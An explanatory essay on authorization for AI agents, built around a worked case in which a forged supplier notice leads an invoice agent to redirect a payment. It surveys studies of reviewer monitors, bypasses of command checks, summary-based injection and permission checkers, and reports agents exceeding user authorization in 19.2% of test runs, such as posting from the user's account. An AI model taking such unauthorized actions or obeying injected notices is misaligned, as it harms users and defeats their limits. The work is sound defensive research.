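Adding agents often did not add checks. A sub-agent started by Codex's main agent has the same authority as its parent, so either can act alone. Chen and colleagues call this *authority replication*. In *authority separation*, an outcome requires both participants. When they turned on Gemini CLI's reviewing model in its default mode, the average number of participants required rose from 1.86 to 2.84, while the possible outcomes stayed the same.

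The measurements cover what is possible, not how often it happens. They give every outcome equal weight and treat a reviewer who approves everything the same as a careful one. The researchers may have missed some routes, in which case the systems can do more than the measurements show. They found ways around the command checks in Codex and OpenCode and reported them privately to the developers. The severity of these bypasses depended on whether a sandbox still confined the command.

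The method for coding agents also applies to payment agents. Alice's company divides the work between an invoice agent and a payment agent. If the invoice agent can run shell commands on a machine that stores a banking key, it can pay without the payment agent, and the single-use capability no longer limits what the company's agents can do.

### Premise 4: the principal intended whatever the permissions allow

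Suppose the first three premises hold. Alice writes, "Pay the invoice for this morning's delivery," without naming the supplier. Her delegation covers one payment of up to 2,000 euros to any supplier in the company's register, and policy allows such a payment without further approval.

The delivery came from supplier 208. Supplier 311, which also sells to the company, has sent the shared invoice inbox a false notice that it now collects payments for supplier 208. The invoice agent reads the notice along with the invoice and passes on a task to pay 1,840 euros to supplier 311.

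| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Session | Alice logged in at 09:05 with two factors |
| Workload | The payment agent proves that it holds its key |
| Delegation | Alice → invoice agent → payment agent, with no widening |
| Capability | One payment of 1,840 euros to supplier 311, unused and unexpired |
| Payee | Supplier 311 is in the register, and the account is its own |
| Request | The signature covers the payee and the amount |
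| Record | Complete, with Alice as the principal |

Every check passes, but the money goes to the wrong company. Bucci and colleagues describe such attacks as using valid authority for an invalid action. The records may later lead an auditor to the notice, but they gave the bank no reason to refuse the payment.

Dantuluri and Sundi define their confused-deputy threat in almost these terms, as an authorized agent put to an unintended use, and they report that the broker blocks it. But a broker that checks a tool and a resource against a grant can block a misuse only if it falls outside the grant, and Supplier 311 falls inside it.

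Agents also exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks built from documented cases in which agents had gone beyond what a user asked. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account. The test environment deliberately left such actions technically possible. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models, the agent took an action the user had not authorized.

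In matched pairs of tasks, this happened more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to consult, so some of that difference may come from the kinds of task in which agents ask.

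### Adding a purpose to the permission

One reply is to put the purpose into the permission itself. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, published in October, describe a monitor outside the model that checks six conditions before any action that moves data. Applied to the payment to supplier 311, they might look like this:

```
holder       payment-agent/run-93 is the capability's holder
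purpose      accounts/pay/delivery is within accounts/pay
operation    "pay" is among the permitted operations
labels       "invoice-data" is among the permitted data labels
destination  supplier-311 is among the permitted destinations
lineage      every capability back to Alice's grant is active
```

A purpose is a string with slashes, like a file path. An action's purpose falls within the permitted one if the two strings are equal or if the action's string begins with the permitted string followed by a slash. Handoffs can only narrow a capability.

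Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on 45 attacked cases across five kinds of office work, such as summarizing contracts and reviewing code. One small open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and another did so in 44, and the monitor blocked every one. In longer conversations with one of the models, the share of attacked runs that leaked data fell from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents completed every legitimate task.

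All the remaining leaks came from code review, where the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read. The researchers prove that no monitor that ignores the content and amount of data can prevent such a leak, because it must treat a harmless comment and one that contains a secret the same way if both meet the six conditions. Similarly, if suppliers 208 and 311 are both permitted destinations for the same purpose, the monitor can't distinguish the right payment from the wrong one when Alice's agent pays.

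The purpose condition may also contribute less than the name "purpose-bound" suggests. In tests of complete workflows, a plain list of permitted destinations allowed the same 20% of leaks as DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard did better than the list in ten other cases, where an agent acted after a revocation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, but those gains came from the lineage and label conditions. The reported tests don't isolate any attack that the purpose condition alone stopped.

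### Who states the purpose

In DelegateGuard, a trusted component called an *adapter* writes the purpose and the other limits into the first capability, which the prototype does from templates. The agent then names a purpose for each action it proposes, so a misled agent can name the right one. The protection therefore depends on the adapter's limits. When these allowed one unnecessary external destination, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor was unchanged.

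Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, want the user's task to define what an agent is permitted to do. They point out that a $500 spending limit doesn't authorize an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. In their design, each service receives the user's task and uses a language model to translate it into the exact call the service should expect. Ordinary software then compares the agent's calls with the expected one.

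Some values become known only during the task. If the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't change it, and Chase accepts only a quarter of that amount. If the balance is 400 dollars, Chase accepts a payment of 100 dollars and rejects one of 101. The system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the researchers' benchmark and blocked all 634 altered calls.

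Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully. If Alice had written "Pay invoice 4471 from supplier 208", her request would have met the first assumption, and a bank that compared the payment with it would have refused to pay supplier 311. Her actual request didn't name a supplier, so the bank would have no payee to check the payment against. The bank would also have to receive her request, which it doesn't do today.

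An outside party may also influence the statement of purpose. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes a merchant that claims in its terms that a 50-dollar purchase needs authorization for up to 80 dollars and that the payee will be known only at checkout. In the scenario, someone has also changed the instructions of the sub-agent that compares the mandate with the buyer's request, so that it accepts deviations that seem justified. The resulting mandate allows up to 80 dollars and doesn't restrict the payee, and the shopping agent signs the later mandates with its proper key.

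When agent software replaces a conversation with a model's summary, as it did with Ben's, even a clear request can change before a policy engine reads it. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) observed 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the software inserted the summary as a user message, and some authorization systems look for the user's request in user messages.

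In one of their tests, the user had named a payee for the rent, and an attacker's notice listed a different account. Policies that one model wrote from the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, and those written by another model did so in 59%. Policies written from the user's original words never permitted it.

Fei and colleagues therefore authenticate each user message on arrival and pass it unchanged to the policy engine, while the agent still reads the summary. With this change, no attack succeeded in 40 attacked runs. If any message is missing, altered or out of order, the engine permits nothing.

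### Checking an action against the purpose

An authentic request may still lack the rule that a checker needs. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the models that automatically approve actions in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. On a set of software operations tasks, these checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the permitted scope.

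For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor any tool output had stated the relevant limit. In one case, the user asked an agent to delete old files but didn't mention that only the user's own files were in scope. When the researchers added the missing rules, the checkers' error rates on those actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules in place, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

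Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the benchmark's answer key, so these figures measure how well the checkers work when somebody has already written the right rule, not whether users would write it. Alice may not think to mention that only the company that made the delivery should receive the money.

The supplier case also calls for a check on the payee. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls a value like supplier 311 *trusted but unauthorized*, because it appears in a trusted source but isn't the one the user wanted. In the paper's tests, a check on where each value came from let through all 50 attacks of this type. The paper's own system also compares the value with a structured record of what the user authorized, and it blocked all 50 attacks while allowing 50 similar legitimate tasks.

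In that test, the researchers supplied the correct record of the user's intent and maintained the directory of names by hand. In a separate set of 20 legitimate tasks, the system blocked five because the directory gave a different address from the one in the task. Ameur and colleagues therefore showed that comparing values with a known intention works, but not that software can reliably infer the intention.

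When Alice leaves the payee to a document, Fei and colleagues prove that reading the document more carefully can help only so much. Consider a system that sees text with no proof of who wrote it. Let p(genuine) be the probability that it permits a payment based on a genuine notice, and p(forged) the same for a forged one. Then

```
p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D
```

where D is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. If the attacker copies the format and style of genuine notices perfectly, D is 0, and the system will accept forged notices exactly as often as genuine ones. A better model doesn't change this limit. The system needs evidence of where the notice came from.

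Alice's company could require supplier 208 to sign any change to its payment details, or it could take the payee from the purchase order that its own staff created before the delivery. With either control, the accounting system would refuse to pay supplier 311, even though supplier 311 is in the register. Neither control would help if supplier 208 sent a genuine, signed invoice for goods it never delivered. To catch that, the accounting system would also need a delivery record from the warehouse.
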